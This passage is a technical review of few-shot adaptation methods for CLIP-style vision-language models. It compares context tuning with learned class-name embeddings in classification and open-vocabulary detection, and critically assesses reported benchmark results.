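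Yao and colleagues looked at how far the text features had moved. Across the 11 datasets, CoOp tended to lose more on new classes where its text features lay further from those of the hand-written template. The texture dataset had both the largest distance and the largest relative loss, 20.6%. Datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive, but they went on to test it by limiting the movement. Their method, KgCoOp, adds a penalty to CoOp's loss:

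$$L=L_{\text{CoOp}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert w_i-w_i^{\text{CLIP}}\rVert^2$$

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the text feature of base class i with the learned context, w<sub>i</sub><sup>CLIP</sup> is its text feature with the hand-written template, and N is the number of base classes. The penalty applies only to base classes, but all names share the context, so it also constrains the text features of new classes.

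With λ = 8, the average squared distance on ImageNet fell from 0.18 to 0.006. For features of length 1, these distances correspond to angles of about 24 and 4 degrees. New-class accuracy over the 11 datasets rose from 68.0% in the paper's own CoOp run to 73.6%, while base accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.7%. Adding the same penalty to CoCoOp raised new-class accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered base accuracy by 2.5. Only the penalty changed in these comparisons, so they are good evidence that the movement of the text features causes much of the harm to new-class accuracy.

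Khattak and colleagues' PromptSRC puts trained vectors into both encoders, so it changes the image features as well as the text features. It keeps the image features, the text features (averaged over 60 templates) and the predicted probabilities close to those of unadapted CLIP. It also averages the trained vectors over training, with most weight on the middle.

Without these constraints, the same trained vectors reached 84.2% on base classes and 71.8% on new ones. Keeping the features and predictions close to CLIP's raised new-class accuracy to 75.4% without lowering base-class accuracy, and the averaging and extra templates raised it to 76.1%. On average, PromptSRC therefore outperformed unadapted CLIP on both base and new classes.

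OGEN, a method by Zang and colleagues, instead adds artificial examples of unknown classes to training. Given the name of an unknown class, it finds the three known classes with the most similar text features and combines their image features into a feature for the unknown one. For a raccoon, it might use pictures of cats and bears. Together with a second technique that uses earlier stages of training to restrain later ones, this raised CoOp's new-class accuracy from 63.2% to 69.5%, still below CLIP's 74.2%.

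### The trade-off in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have weakened the trade-off without removing it. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds it in most of the methods it tests, although adding CaPT, which it introduces, improved all five on both base and new classes. *CoCoA-Mix* (2025) also reports gains on both. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (2026) describes the trade-off as common and attributes it partly to class names containing too little information to keep the context from overfitting.

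On the same 11 datasets, *ProCAP* (2026) reaches 85.4% on base classes and 77.6% on new ones. That is 16 points above unadapted CLIP on base classes but 3.4 points above on new ones, so most of the progress since 2021 has been on classes with training pictures. The gains tend to look larger in comparisons with CoOp, partly because papers such as *MMLoP* (2026) still copy CoOp's 63.2% from the 2022 experiment instead of the higher figure from the later run.

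*Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the underlying problem is using one context for two purposes. It measures the directions in which the classification loss and a KgCoOp-like penalty pull a trained context, and finds that they conflict in all eight cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forces on the context must roughly cancel when training settles, so some conflict is expected.

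The better evidence comes from training two contexts, one mainly for the base classes and one to stay near CLIP, and mixing the resulting text features. Compared with an earlier method that pursues both aims with one context, this improved the harmonic mean by 0.78 points when starting from CoOp and by 0.33 when starting from KgCoOp. Separating the two aims seems to help slightly.

A stronger encoder makes a larger difference. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues tested PE-Core, a newer family of image-text encoders, in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026). With typed names and no labelled pictures, a PE-Core model the size of ViT-B/16 averaged 79.7% over the 11 datasets, compared with 65.3% for CLIP.

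### When the name carries no meaning

All these scores come from datasets whose new classes mostly have familiar names. A context can make "river" work better for satellite images because the text encoder already connects that word with rivers. If the encoder has learned nothing useful about a name, even a well-chosen context can do little to help. Parisot and colleagues observe that context tuning still classifies by the hand-written name and so depends on its quality.

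With a shared context, only the name differs between classes, so the inputs for two coined names differ only in the names' fragments. Training might find a context that happens to separate a few such names, but it has to use the same context vectors for all of them.

CoOp's class-specific variant escapes this limit because it learns separate context vectors for each class, which can describe the object even if the name does not. In effect, these vectors act as a long learned name with the old name attached. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this variant worked better than a shared context on cars, flowers and aircraft, but mostly did worse with fewer than eight pictures per class.

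Bensaid and colleagues offer a way to express how much a name is worth. In their simplified model, the pictures of a class scatter around a centre with variance σ², and the text feature of its name misses that centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n pictures with average x̄ and a text feature t is

$$\hat m=\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

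so the name counts as much as κ labelled pictures. They estimate κ at 4 to 8 for encoders of CLIP's type. That is an average over many names. By the same formula, a name whose text feature typically misses by three times as much would be worth only a ninth as many pictures, or less than one.

Methods that protect performance on new classes can hurt it when a class name is unfamiliar. KgCoOp's penalty keeps each text feature near its original position, but that position is wrong for a name like "anarsa". OGEN uses the text feature of an unknown class to choose its nearest known classes, so a misplaced feature would lead it to combine pictures from the wrong classes.

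Context tuning and learned names change different parts of the sentence, so a user could combine them, as Parisot and colleagues suggest, using a context suited to the kind of picture and new embeddings for the names that fail. They found that hand-written templates suited to each dataset improved accuracy by 2.2 points over a standard template when the candidate list included both learned and typed names. A learned context might add more, though it would again change the text features of all the typed names.

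## Learning to Name Classes: one learned vector per category

Parisot and colleagues learn names for categories, such as a flower species or a car model, whereas PALAVRA and Textual Inversion learn a name for a single object. Each category name must distinguish its category from dozens or hundreds of similar ones. They tested the method on ordinary classification and detection datasets, where most classes already have usable names. The experiments therefore mainly show how much a learned name improves on a mediocre one, and how it affects the typed names used alongside it.

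### Training the names together

CLIP stores its token embeddings in a matrix E with V rows, one per vocabulary entry, and F numbers in each row. The method adds a second matrix with one row for each of the N classes:

$$\begin{bmatrix}E\\ E^{l}\end{bmatrix},\qquad E\in\mathbb{R}^{V\times F},\quad E^{l}\in\mathbb{R}^{N\times F}$$

A placeholder replaces the name of class i in the template, so that the text encoder g receives the new row e<sub>i</sub> in its place:

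$$t_i=[\text{"a photo of a"},\,e_i,\,\text{"."}],\qquad w_i=g(t_i)$$

The row starts as the mean of the embeddings of the old name's m tokens:

$$e_i^{(0)}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}e_{i,k}$$

This starting point is identical to the typed name if the name is one token, but only approximates a longer name, because averaging blends the words and discards their order.

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as CoOp, but adjusts only the new rows. Each row belongs to one class, but the loss compares every picture with all the names, so training also pushes each name away from pictures of the other classes.

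For classification, Parisot and colleagues used 16 pictures per class and averaged the results of three runs. They used one vector per class throughout, except in a detection experiment that tried two to eight. The extra vectors brought little or no improvement and made results less stable for classes with few pictures.

### Results on eleven datasets

The next table gives average accuracy in percent on the 11 datasets of the base/new protocol. Both typed and learned names use hand-written, dataset-specific templates where these exist. The method learns names only for base classes.

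| Classes in the list | Typed names | CoOp | Learned names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classes | 69.4 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| New classes | 74.2 | 64.1 | 74.2 |
| Base and new together | 65.2 | 65.7 | 68.7 |

On the base classes, learned names and CoOp perform almost equally on average, but their strengths are on different datasets. Learned names were ahead on cars (80.6% against 77.3%) and aircraft (43.7% against 40.5%), whose classes have technical names. CoOp was ahead on ImageNet (76.4% against 74.7%) and on the scenes of SUN397 (80.6% against 79.1%), where most names are ordinary words. This fits the difference between the methods, since CoOp's context is shared across classes and cannot correct individual names.

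The averages also hide some losses. This selection from the supplement by Parisot and colleagues includes a later experiment in which they learned the new classes' names as well:

| Dataset | Base classes: typed | Base classes: learned | One list: all typed | One list: base names learned | One list: all learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 72.2 | 98.5 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 96.3 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 56.4 | 91.3 | 47.7 | 59.5 | 76.5 |
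| DTD (textures) | 53.4 | 80.1 | 44.5 | 57.6 | 66.8 |
| Aircraft | 27.6 | 43.7 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
| ImageNet | 72.4 | 74.7 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Cars | 63.3 | 80.6 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 80.9 |
| Pets | 91.3 | 93.7 | 89.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| Food | 90.1 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 81.5 | 81.6 |

On food, learned names did worse than typed ones, even on the classes they were trained for. CoOp also lost accuracy, but less, falling to 88.0%. When the encoder already handles a typed name well, learning a replacement from 16 pictures can evidently reduce accuracy.

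### What the guarantee covers

The text feature of a new class depends on the template, the embeddings of its typed name and the frozen text encoder. Training changes none of these, and the encoder processes each name in a separate sentence, so the learned embeddings can't affect the new class's feature. With the same template, the new classes therefore keep exactly the same text features and accuracy as before. The 74.2% in the table follows from this design and would be the same if the learned names were random vectors.

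Learning to Name Classes leaves typed names unchanged, so it can neither reduce nor improve accuracy on new classes. Other methods can improve it. When Bensaid and colleagues adapted PE-Core, the newer encoder, typed names scored 85.8% on new classes, and KgCoOp, the context tuning method that keeps text features near their original positions, raised this to 86.8%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover pictures for which learned and typed names compete. The softmax depends only on differences between similarities, so raising every base name's similarity by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine how high the learned names score overall relative to typed names.

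Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a new class has similarity 0.28 with its own typed name and 0.25 with the closest base name. If training raises all the base names' similarities by 0.04, the base name scores 0.29 and the picture is misclassified, although accuracy within the base and new groups is unchanged. If training lowered them instead, pictures of base classes would be assigned to typed names. A single learned name can also match the wrong pictures, because training includes no pictures of new classes and the loss therefore never penalises a match with them.

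Accuracy drops when the base and new halves are tested in one list instead of separately, and learning the base names makes the drop larger. In a rough calculation that assumes both halves have equally many test pictures, typed names average 71.8% when the halves are tested separately and 65.2% in one list, a drop of 6.6 points. With learned base names, the figures are 78.5% and 68.7%, a drop of 9.8 points. On cars, the drop grows from about 4 points to 15. Tested separately, the half of the car models with learned names gained 17 points and the other half did not change, but accuracy on the full list fell by 2 points.

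Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoOp*, who are not the Zhou and Yang behind CoOp, describe the problem by splitting the probability of a class in two:

$$P(\text{class}\mid x)=P(\text{group}\mid x)\times P(\text{class}\mid \text{group},x)$$

The usual base/new test measures how well a model classifies pictures within the base group and within the new group, but not how well it tells which group a picture belongs to. On the car dataset, CoOp was worse than unadapted CLIP at telling the groups apart. The basic version of one remedy uses unadapted CLIP to pick the group and applies the tuned context only to pictures assigned to the base group. Learned names would fit the same scheme, with CLIP using the typed names to pick the group. But the typed names that most need replacing would also make that choice unreliable.

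Hua, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenworldAUC* that accuracy on one list has its own weakness, because it depends on the proportion of test pictures from base and new classes. A model that recognises 80% of base pictures and 50% of new ones scores 65% if the two groups are equal in size, 77% if 90% of the pictures show base classes, and 53% if only 10% do. Their alternative measure does not depend on this proportion. It draws one picture from each group and measures how often the model both classifies each correctly within its group and rates the base picture as more likely than the new one to show a base class.

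Learned names are not clearly the best choice for a mixed list. In the same kind of test by Zhou and colleagues, CoCoOp scored 69.1%, slightly above the 68.7% for learned names. However, CoCoOp is slower and loses accuracy on new classes tested alone.

### Learning the names in two stages

A user may start with some base classes and receive pictures of new ones later. To imitate this, Parisot and colleagues first learned names for the base classes, then learned names for the new classes without access to the base pictures. Accuracy on the new classes rose to 85.9%, against 84.4% for CoOp. On the full list of classes, learned names reached 76.3% and CoOp 71.7%.

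CoOp uses one context for all classes, so the second stage also changes the text features of the base classes. The names learned in the first stage do not change. The car dataset gained the most from the second stage, rising from 63.1% to 80.9% on the full list.

But names from different stages were never trained against each other. By the same rough calculation as before, moving from separate lists to one list still lowers accuracy by about 8 points. For aircraft, accuracy is 43.7% on the first half of the classes and 62.4% on the second, but only 35.6% on all of them together. On pets and food, learned names are still less accurate than typed ones on the full list, even though every class now has a name learned from 16 pictures. Training all the names together would let the loss separate them, but it requires keeping the old pictures.

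### How much the template still matters

Seven of the 11 datasets have their own hand-written template, such as "a centered satellite photo of {name}." or "a photo of a {name}, a type of aircraft." The other four (Cars, ImageNet, Caltech101 and SUN397) use the standard "a photo of a {name}."

The choice of template hardly affects accuracy on the base classes alone, which is 82.7% with the standard template and 82.8% with the special ones. A learned vector can encode any information the template leaves out, including the fact that the object is an aircraft, while a typed name still needs the template to supply that context. Special templates therefore help more when the list contains both learned and typed names, raising accuracy from 66.5% to 68.7%. About two thirds of that 2.2-point gain comes from the satellite and aircraft datasets, which improve by about 8 points each. With the standard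 template, aircraft accuracy on the mixed list was only 19.4%.

Once all the names are learned, the gain from special templates shrinks to 0.6 points, most of it again from aircraft. The template therefore matters little to a user who replaces every name, but a user who mixes learned and typed names should choose one that suits the typed names.

### Learned names in object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object and names it. Parisot and colleagues used the detector OWL-ViT, which Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues built from a pretrained image-text encoder in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2022). OWL-ViT uses each output of the image encoder to predict a box and a feature for the box's contents, rather than combining the outputs into one image feature. It then compares each box's feature with the text features of the names, as CLIP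 does for a whole picture. A learned name can therefore replace a typed one without any change to the detector.

The main test was LVIS, which has 1,203 classes. A class is rare if it has at most 10 training pictures, common if it has 11 to 100, and frequent if it has more. Parisot and colleagues learned the names from a tenth of the LVIS training data, chosen to balance the classes. The scores below are average precision on a small validation set. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

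| Detector's training on LVIS | Names learned for | All | Frequent | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No classes | 25.3 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| None | Frequent and common | 25.7 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 19.0 |
| None | All classes at once | 26.6 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| None | Frequent and common, then rare | 26.0 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Frequent and common | No classes | 28.8 | 34.4 | 24.7 | 17.7 |
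| Frequent and common | Frequent and common | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.9 | 20.3 |
| Frequent and common | Rare only | 30.4 | 34.5 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| Frequent and common | All classes at once | 34.5 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 28.5 |
| Frequent and common | Frequent and common, then rare | 34.1 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| All classes | No classes | 34.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 | 19.1 |

Learning names for all classes, including the rare ones, raised the rare score from 17.6 to 19.8, and from 17.7 to 28.5 when the detector had first been fine-tuned without the rare classes. Neither gain therefore shows that the detector generalises to classes without training pictures. Parisot and colleagues attribute the larger gain after fine-tuning to better boxes, which make their contents easier to name.

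Learning only the rare classes' names gave the highest score on those classes, 34.5. When all the names are learned together, the frequent classes still supply more examples despite the balancing. Using all the training data instead of a balanced tenth of it raised the score on frequent classes from 35.6 to 38.5 but lowered the score on rare classes from 28.5 to 25.4.

When only the frequent and common names were learned and the rare names stayed as typed, the rare score still rose, from 17.7 to 20.3 in the fine-tuned detector. Parisot and colleagues suggest that better names for the other classes reduce confusion with the rare ones. They also say that classes do not compete on LVIS, because an object can have several correct labels. OWL-ViT accordingly gives each name an independent probability instead of applying a softmax. But if the names were fully independent, the scores of the untouched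 rare names could not have changed. Some competition must remain, for instance through a limit on the number of detections kept per picture.

The effect may also be due to chance. On the full validation set, which has more rare classes, Parisot and colleagues measured a rare score of 18.0 both before and after learning the other names. Learning all the names raised it to 25.2, about the same as the 24.8 from fine-tuning the whole detector on all classes, though full fine-tuning scored higher overall (30.5 against 29.3).

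LVIS is a lenient test of whether learned names match the wrong objects. *LVIS* (2019) explains that annotators did not check every picture for every class, and the evaluation ignores a detection if nobody checked that picture for that class, so many false alarms don't lower the score. "Rare" also refers to the number of pictures in LVIS, not in CLIP's training data, so a rare class can have a name that is common in CLIP's training captions.

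A second test used CODA, a collection of unusual objects in street scenes. Parisot and colleagues could learn names for 29 of its 43 classes and kept the typed names for the rest. With these names, the OWL-ViT model not trained on driving data found 50% of the unusual objects, up from 45%, and its average precision on common road users rose from 10 to 17. Detectors trained on driving data found at most 25% of the unusual objects, but their average precision on common road users was 25 to 30.

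The paper adds up four such scores and concludes that learning names alone (1.45) slightly outperformed fine-tuning the detector on driving pictures (1.44). But the fine-tuned detector's four scores add up to 1.50, so either the total or one of the scores is wrong, and the comparison can't support the conclusion.

### A detector that reads all the names together

The guarantee for typed names depends on each name having its own sentence. GLIP, another detector, puts all the names in a single text input and combines text and image information before predicting. Adding a learned name can therefore change how GLIP represents the typed names next to it, even though every weight stays frozen.

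In *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting*, Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2025) learned names from three examples per class on 13 small datasets. This raised average precision from 53.2 with ordinary typed names to 61.9. To test the effect of competing names, they then added the typed names of all the classes from the other datasets as distractors. Average precision fell to 56.3 with learned names and 48.5 with typed names, a relative loss of about 9% in both cases. Part of this loss was a measurement error, because some pictures contain unlabelled objects that match a distractor.

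These learned names were therefore about as robust as typed ones, which seems at odds with the result on cars. The likely reason is that the distractors were easy. The datasets cover things as different as raccoons, pistols and potholes, whereas the car models in the two halves of the classification dataset closely resemble each other.

Ruis and colleagues also compared starting points for the learned names. They started from the old name's token vectors, keeping one vector per token instead of averaging them. On 37 pet breeds, other starts, including random vectors and unrelated words like "potato", gave results within about 2 points of this but needed at least three times as much training. The start mattered more when they used the name in a new setting. For a small robot called Vector, detection with a name started from "vector" also picked up vector graphics, while detection with a name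 started from random numbers sometimes missed the robot in drawings and 3D models.

### What the learned names resemble

A learned vector has no spelling, but its text feature can be compared with those of real words. Parisot and colleagues put each learned name into "a photo of a {name}" and looked for the closest match among 3,031 object names in the same template. This is sounder than searching for the nearest token embedding, because a name's meaning depends on how the encoder processes it.

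Some matches show that the original label was poor. LVIS labels a kind of overshoe "arctic", and the learned name came closest to "boot". CODA's "tricycle" moved towards "rickshaw" and "cart", which better describe the vehicles in the dataset's pictures. Several British terms moved towards American ones, such as "wall socket" to "outlet" and "postbox" to "mailbox", presumably because American usage dominates CLIP's captions. Other names became more general, with "cymbal" closest to "musical instrument" and "bell pepper" closest to "vegetable".

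The match for "traffic light" was "screwdriver". The training pictures showed only mobile traffic lights, and some had the wrong label. The comparison is a useful check because a user who notices such a match can go back to the typed name. A person still has to judge whether the match makes sense, since the similarity score alone would not have been enough to spot the problem. The score was 0.41 for "screwdriver", hardly lower than the 0.46 between "arctic" and "boot" or the 0.47 between "postbox" and "mailbox". These scores are only roughly comparable because they come from differently trained detectors.

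On LVIS, the names of rarer classes tended to move furthest from their starting points. Parisot and colleagues take this as a sign that the model connects rare words poorly with pictures. That would agree with the frequency audits, but rarer classes in LVIS also have fewer training pictures, and a name learned from a handful of pictures may move further because it fits their quirks.

### One or two pictures, and the linear probe

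Parisot and colleagues report that with one or two pictures per class, their names do worse than context tuning or using the pictures themselves as queries. This weakness also bears on the later, disputed use of the method as a baseline for missing names. They compare it to the weakness of a linear probe, for which Bensaid and colleagues list average accuracies over the same 11 datasets, with all classes in training and CLIP ViT-B/16 as the encoder:

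| Pictures per class | Linear probe | CoOp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 67.6 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 70.8 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| 8 | 74.5 | 76.8 |
| 16 | 78.8 | 80.0 |

Typed names score 65.1% without any training pictures, and the probe needs about four pictures per class to beat that. With 16 per class, it also beats the 76.3% that learned names reached after two stages. This does not show that the probe is the better classifier, because it had the advantage of training on all the classes at once.

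The ordinary probe does poorly with few pictures in large part because it doesn't use the class names. Bensaid and colleagues built a probe that treats each typed name as an extra training example and penalises weights that move away from the original text features. With one picture per class, it reached 71.1% on the same encoder, 25 points above the ordinary probe. Learned names also start from the old name, but nothing in the loss keeps them near it. LiteEmbed, the later method by Agarwal and colleagues, adds loss terms that do.

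A probe can also guarantee that accuracy on new classes stays the same. Bensaid and colleagues did this by using their probe for the base classes and typed names for the new ones. The guarantee holds as long as the user knows whether a picture belongs to a base class or a new one.

Unlike the probe's weight vector, a learned name can be used in a sentence. Ruis and colleagues trained GLIP on three photographs of a corgi with the prompt "A picture of a corgi puppy", learning new vectors for "corgi puppy". They then used the learned name in a prompt for a stuffed animal of a corgi, and in a picture with both a toy and a live dog, the detector marked only the toy. Typed names and GLIP's own form of prompt tuning failed to separate the two. This is a single example, and GLIP combines text and image information early. Ruis and colleagues consider that design essential for using learned names in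 new sentences, and CLIP lacks it.

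## Few-shot and zero-shot name learning for missing concepts

Most of the classes that Parisot and colleagues renamed already had usable names. In *Reproducible Vision Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre Training*, Chen and colleagues learned names for the 674 out-of-pretraining (OOP) concepts of LAION-Beyond, for which typed names give only 18.7% accuracy. One of their two methods, few-shot name learning (FSNL), uses a few captioned pictures of each concept. The other, zero-shot name learning (ZSNL), starts from unlabelled pictures and a list of names, and must match each name to its pictures.

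### Learning a name from captioned pictures

Parisot and colleagues trained with class labels and a fixed template, but FSNL trains with whole captions. The captions come from the benchmark. One of them, for a fish, reads "The Yellowfin Leatherjacket is hiding in a crevice on a coral reef." The method works as follows:

1. **Add new tokens.** Every OOP name gets its own tokens, even if it consists of familiar words. Training a name for "Yellow Garden Slug" therefore leaves the word "yellow" unchanged in other sentences.
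2. **Choose a starting point.** The new token embeddings start from the input embeddings of BERT, a language model trained only on text.
3. **Match pictures with captions.** Both encoders stay frozen. Training adjusts the new embeddings to lower the contrastive loss that CLIP's developers used for pretraining.
4. **Swap contexts.** FSNL also puts each name into captions written for similar concepts and trains on these sentences too.

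In the contrastive loss, the text feature for picture i is g(T<sub>i</sub>(e<sub>i</sub>)). Here T<sub>i</sub> is the picture's caption with a gap for the name, e<sub>i</sub> are the learned embeddings that fill the gap, and g is the text encoder.

Swapping contexts replaces T<sub>i</sub> with the sentence around another name. Chen and colleagues use the example of a woman pictured in a cheongsam, a Chinese dress. The caption can use the context "People are dressed in [name]" from another piece of clothing, but "This animal is [name]" would make no sense. FSNL therefore swaps contexts only within a domain, such as attire or animals. A swapped context can still get details wrong. For example, the new caption may mention several people when the picture shows one woman. Chen and colleagues accept this noise because swapping makes the training sentences more varied.

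The swapping seems to matter a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' test on the animals, training the embeddings without it improved only modestly on typed names, and adding it produced most of FSNL's gain. Defining similar concepts by domain, by the eight nearest text features or by automatic clustering made little difference. The test covers only one of the nine domains, and one where FSNL does worst.

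A likely reason is that the loss can fall on ordinary captions without a good name embedding. If only one caption in a batch mentions a coral reef, those words already connect it with the picture of the fish, so a better name embedding would lower the loss only slightly. When the same context can surround any animal's name, only the name distinguishes the right caption from the others. A single fixed template, as in the method of Parisot and colleagues, would have the same effect. The ablation does not include that simpler alternative, so it does not show that swapping captions is better than using no captions at all.

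It also does not test the choice to start from BERT's embeddings. These are inputs to a different network, so there is no particular reason to expect them to be meaningful in CLIP's text encoder. For a name like "Italian Stream Frog", CLIP's own embeddings of the words in the name might be a better start, because the encoder already connects "frog" with pictures. In detection tests, Ruis and colleagues found that the starting point had little effect on final accuracy but a large effect on training time.

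### Results with four pictures per concept

The next table gives average accuracy in percent over the nine domains, with four training pictures per OOP concept. All methods use an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. The in-pretraining (IP) concepts have no training pictures, so accuracy on them shows whether adaptation did harm. In the last column, the model chooses from all the names in a domain, both OOP and IP.

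| Method | OOP concepts | IP concepts | Harmonic mean | OOP and IP in one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted OpenCLIP | 18.7 | 53.4 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| CoOp | 58.3 | 38.2 | 45.1 | 40.8 |
| CoCoOp | 27.8 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 23.9 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 68.7 | 46.7 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| "Learning-to-Name" | 39.3 | 43.8 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| FSNL | 77.7 | 53.4 | 62.6 | 60.7 |

FSNL is 9 points more accurate than CLIP-Adapter on the OOP concepts. On the IP concepts, its accuracy is identical to unadapted OpenCLIP's in every domain, as it must be when a list contains only typed names. CoOp, which changes the template around all the names, loses 15 points on the IP concepts, and CLIP-Adapter, which changes the image features, loses 7.

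The combined list is a harder and more informative test, because the model can now wrongly match learned names to pictures of IP concepts. For animals, attire and landmarks, FSNL's accuracy on the combined list is lower than on either group alone, which indicates that the two groups of names compete. Without competition, it would lie between the two separate accuracies. On animals, FSNL scores 51.8% on the OOP concepts, 41.7% on the IP concepts and 36.4% on the combined list. The learned car names of Parisot and colleagues were affected by the same kind of competition. FSNL still beats every other method in the table in all nine domains, by 4 to 11 points.

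The gains vary widely between domains. Accuracy rises from 8.9% to 90.9% on OOP food and from 25.7% to 95.6% on landmarks. But most of the OOP foods have names in non-Latin scripts, and Chen and colleagues do not compare FSNL with typed English names, so it is unclear how much of the gain on food required training.

The results on insects (65.0%), plants (63.9%) and Pokémon (77.9%) are better evidence for learned names because the names in these categories are in the Latin alphabet. FSNL still adds 48 to 62 points on them.

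### How strong were the competing methods?

Chen and colleagues also tested a linear probe, which rivalled FSNL in four of the nine domains and clearly outperformed both context tuning and CLIP-Adapter. On the 11 standard datasets, however, CoOp, a context-tuning method, beats the probe with four pictures per class. This reversal supports the view that the names are the problem, because context tuning benefits from good names, which the standard datasets mostly have and LAION-Beyond does not.

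It also means that much of FSNL's accuracy comes from good image features and four labelled pictures, both of which a classifier can use without a text encoder. Chen and colleagues leave the probe out of the combined test because its vocabulary is fixed. They could have included it by putting its weight vectors in the same list as the text features of typed names, although the scores might need rescaling to be comparable.

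FSNL also uses more information than some of its competitors. CoOp and CLIP-Adapter, as originally designed, use pictures and class names, while FSNL also uses the benchmark's caption for each training picture. The captions might help the text encoder separate an object from its surroundings, but the paper doesn't test the other methods with captions or FSNL without them.

Context tuning gives uneven results. CoCoOp reaches 27.8% on the OOP concepts, less than half of CoOp's 58.3%, whereas the two differ by only about 2 points on the trained classes of the 11 standard datasets. Chen and colleagues raised CoCoOp's batch size from 1 to 16 to save time, but they report that this improved its accuracy, so the cause of the weak result is unclear. They treated CLIP-Adapter more favourably. The recommended learning rate of 0.00001 hardly changed its performance, so they raised the rate to 0.01 and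 obtained a much stronger baseline.

The most doubtful comparison is with "Learning-to-Name", for which Chen and colleagues cite the paper by Parisot and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say the method relies on an extra subnetwork that processes the existing name embeddings, and they blame this subnetwork for the method's failure on OOP names. The original method has no such subnetwork and trains one new embedding per class, much as FSNL does.

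The reported scores confirm that the baseline differs from the original method. If the template stays the same, the original method cannot change accuracy on a list of typed names, yet the baseline's IP accuracy is 43.8%, almost 10 points below OpenCLIP's. The gap between 39.3% and 77.7% is therefore weak evidence of how FSNL compares with the method it most resembles. FSNL's ablation offers a closer comparison because it includes embedding training without context swapping, but it still uses captions and the BERT starting point.

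### Naming unlabelled pictures

ZSNL is for a user who has a list of unfamiliar names and a pile of pictures, but does not know which name belongs to which picture. In the experiments, the pile holds 16 pictures of each OOP concept with the labels removed. The method also uses 16 labelled pictures of each IP concept in the same domain, and it proceeds in four steps:

1. **Learn how to group pictures.** ZSNL adds one trained linear layer to the frozen image encoder. Half of the training loss brings labelled IP pictures of the same class together, and the other half groups the unlabelled OOP pictures. The labelled pictures show how fine the groups should be, for example whether to separate species or only snakes from frogs.
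2. **Find the centres.** It averages the image features in each group.
3. **Match groups with names.** It compares each centre with the text feature of every typed OOP name, then assigns each name to exactly one group.
4. **Train the names.** It treats the assigned names as labels, keeps the pictures with the most confident group assignments and trains name embeddings on them as in FSNL.

The third step uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one assignment. If m<sub>k</sub> is the centre of group k and w<sub>i</sub> the text feature of name i, the algorithm finds the assignment π with the largest total similarity:

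$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_k\cos(m_k,w_{\pi(k)})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that group A has similarity 0.24 with name 1 and 0.22 with name 2, while group B has 0.25 with name 1 and 0.19 with name 2. Both groups are closest to name 1. The total similarity is 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.43 if A gets name 1, and 0.22 + 0.25 = 0.47 if B gets it, so the algorithm gives name 1 to B and name 2 to A. Matching all the groups together can make use of text features that are too poorly placed to classify single pictures. But a wrong match takes a name away from the group it belongs to, so mistakes tend to cause further mistakes.

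The next table gives percent accuracy on the OOP concepts. TransCLIP, a competing method, also uses the unlabelled pictures and classifies them jointly, but it keeps the typed names. The FSNL results show what four labelled pictures add.

| Domain | Typed names | TransCLIP | ZSNL | FSNL, 4 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 19.7 | 21.8 | 25.7 | 51.8 |
| Insects and spiders | 16.9 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 65.0 |
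| Plants and fungi | 15.7 | 16.8 | 26.4 | 63.9 |
| Pokémon | 15.5 | 19.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |
| Architecture | 22.5 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 88.0 |
| Attire | 16.2 | 19.1 | 34.9 | 80.5 |
| Folk art | 27.1 | 29.3 | 27.6 | 86.2 |
| Food | 8.9 | 10.1 | 29.4 | 90.9 |
| Landmarks | 25.7 | 29.5 | 43.9 | 95.6 |
| Average | 18.7 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 77.7 |

ZSNL uses no labelled OOP pictures, yet it nearly doubles the average accuracy achieved with typed names. Its gains are largest on Pokémon, where accuracy rises from 15.5% to 62.7%. On folk art, it gains only half a point and does worse than TransCLIP.

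The quality of the image features does not explain this contrast. The frozen encoder's features cluster folk art well (77%) and Pokémon poorly (36%), the reverse of what ZSNL's results would suggest. FSNL reaches 86% on folk art, so the features are good enough there. The first step, grouping the images, may have helped the Pokémon more. Chen and colleagues found that for Pokémon, learning to group from labelled IP pictures worked better than k-means clustering, while k-means did better for animals.

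The matching is therefore the likely weak point for folk art, but the reason is not obvious. Many folk art names are in non-Latin scripts, but food has an even larger share of such names and gained 20 points. Chen and colleagues do not report the share of groups that received the right name, which would help settle the question.

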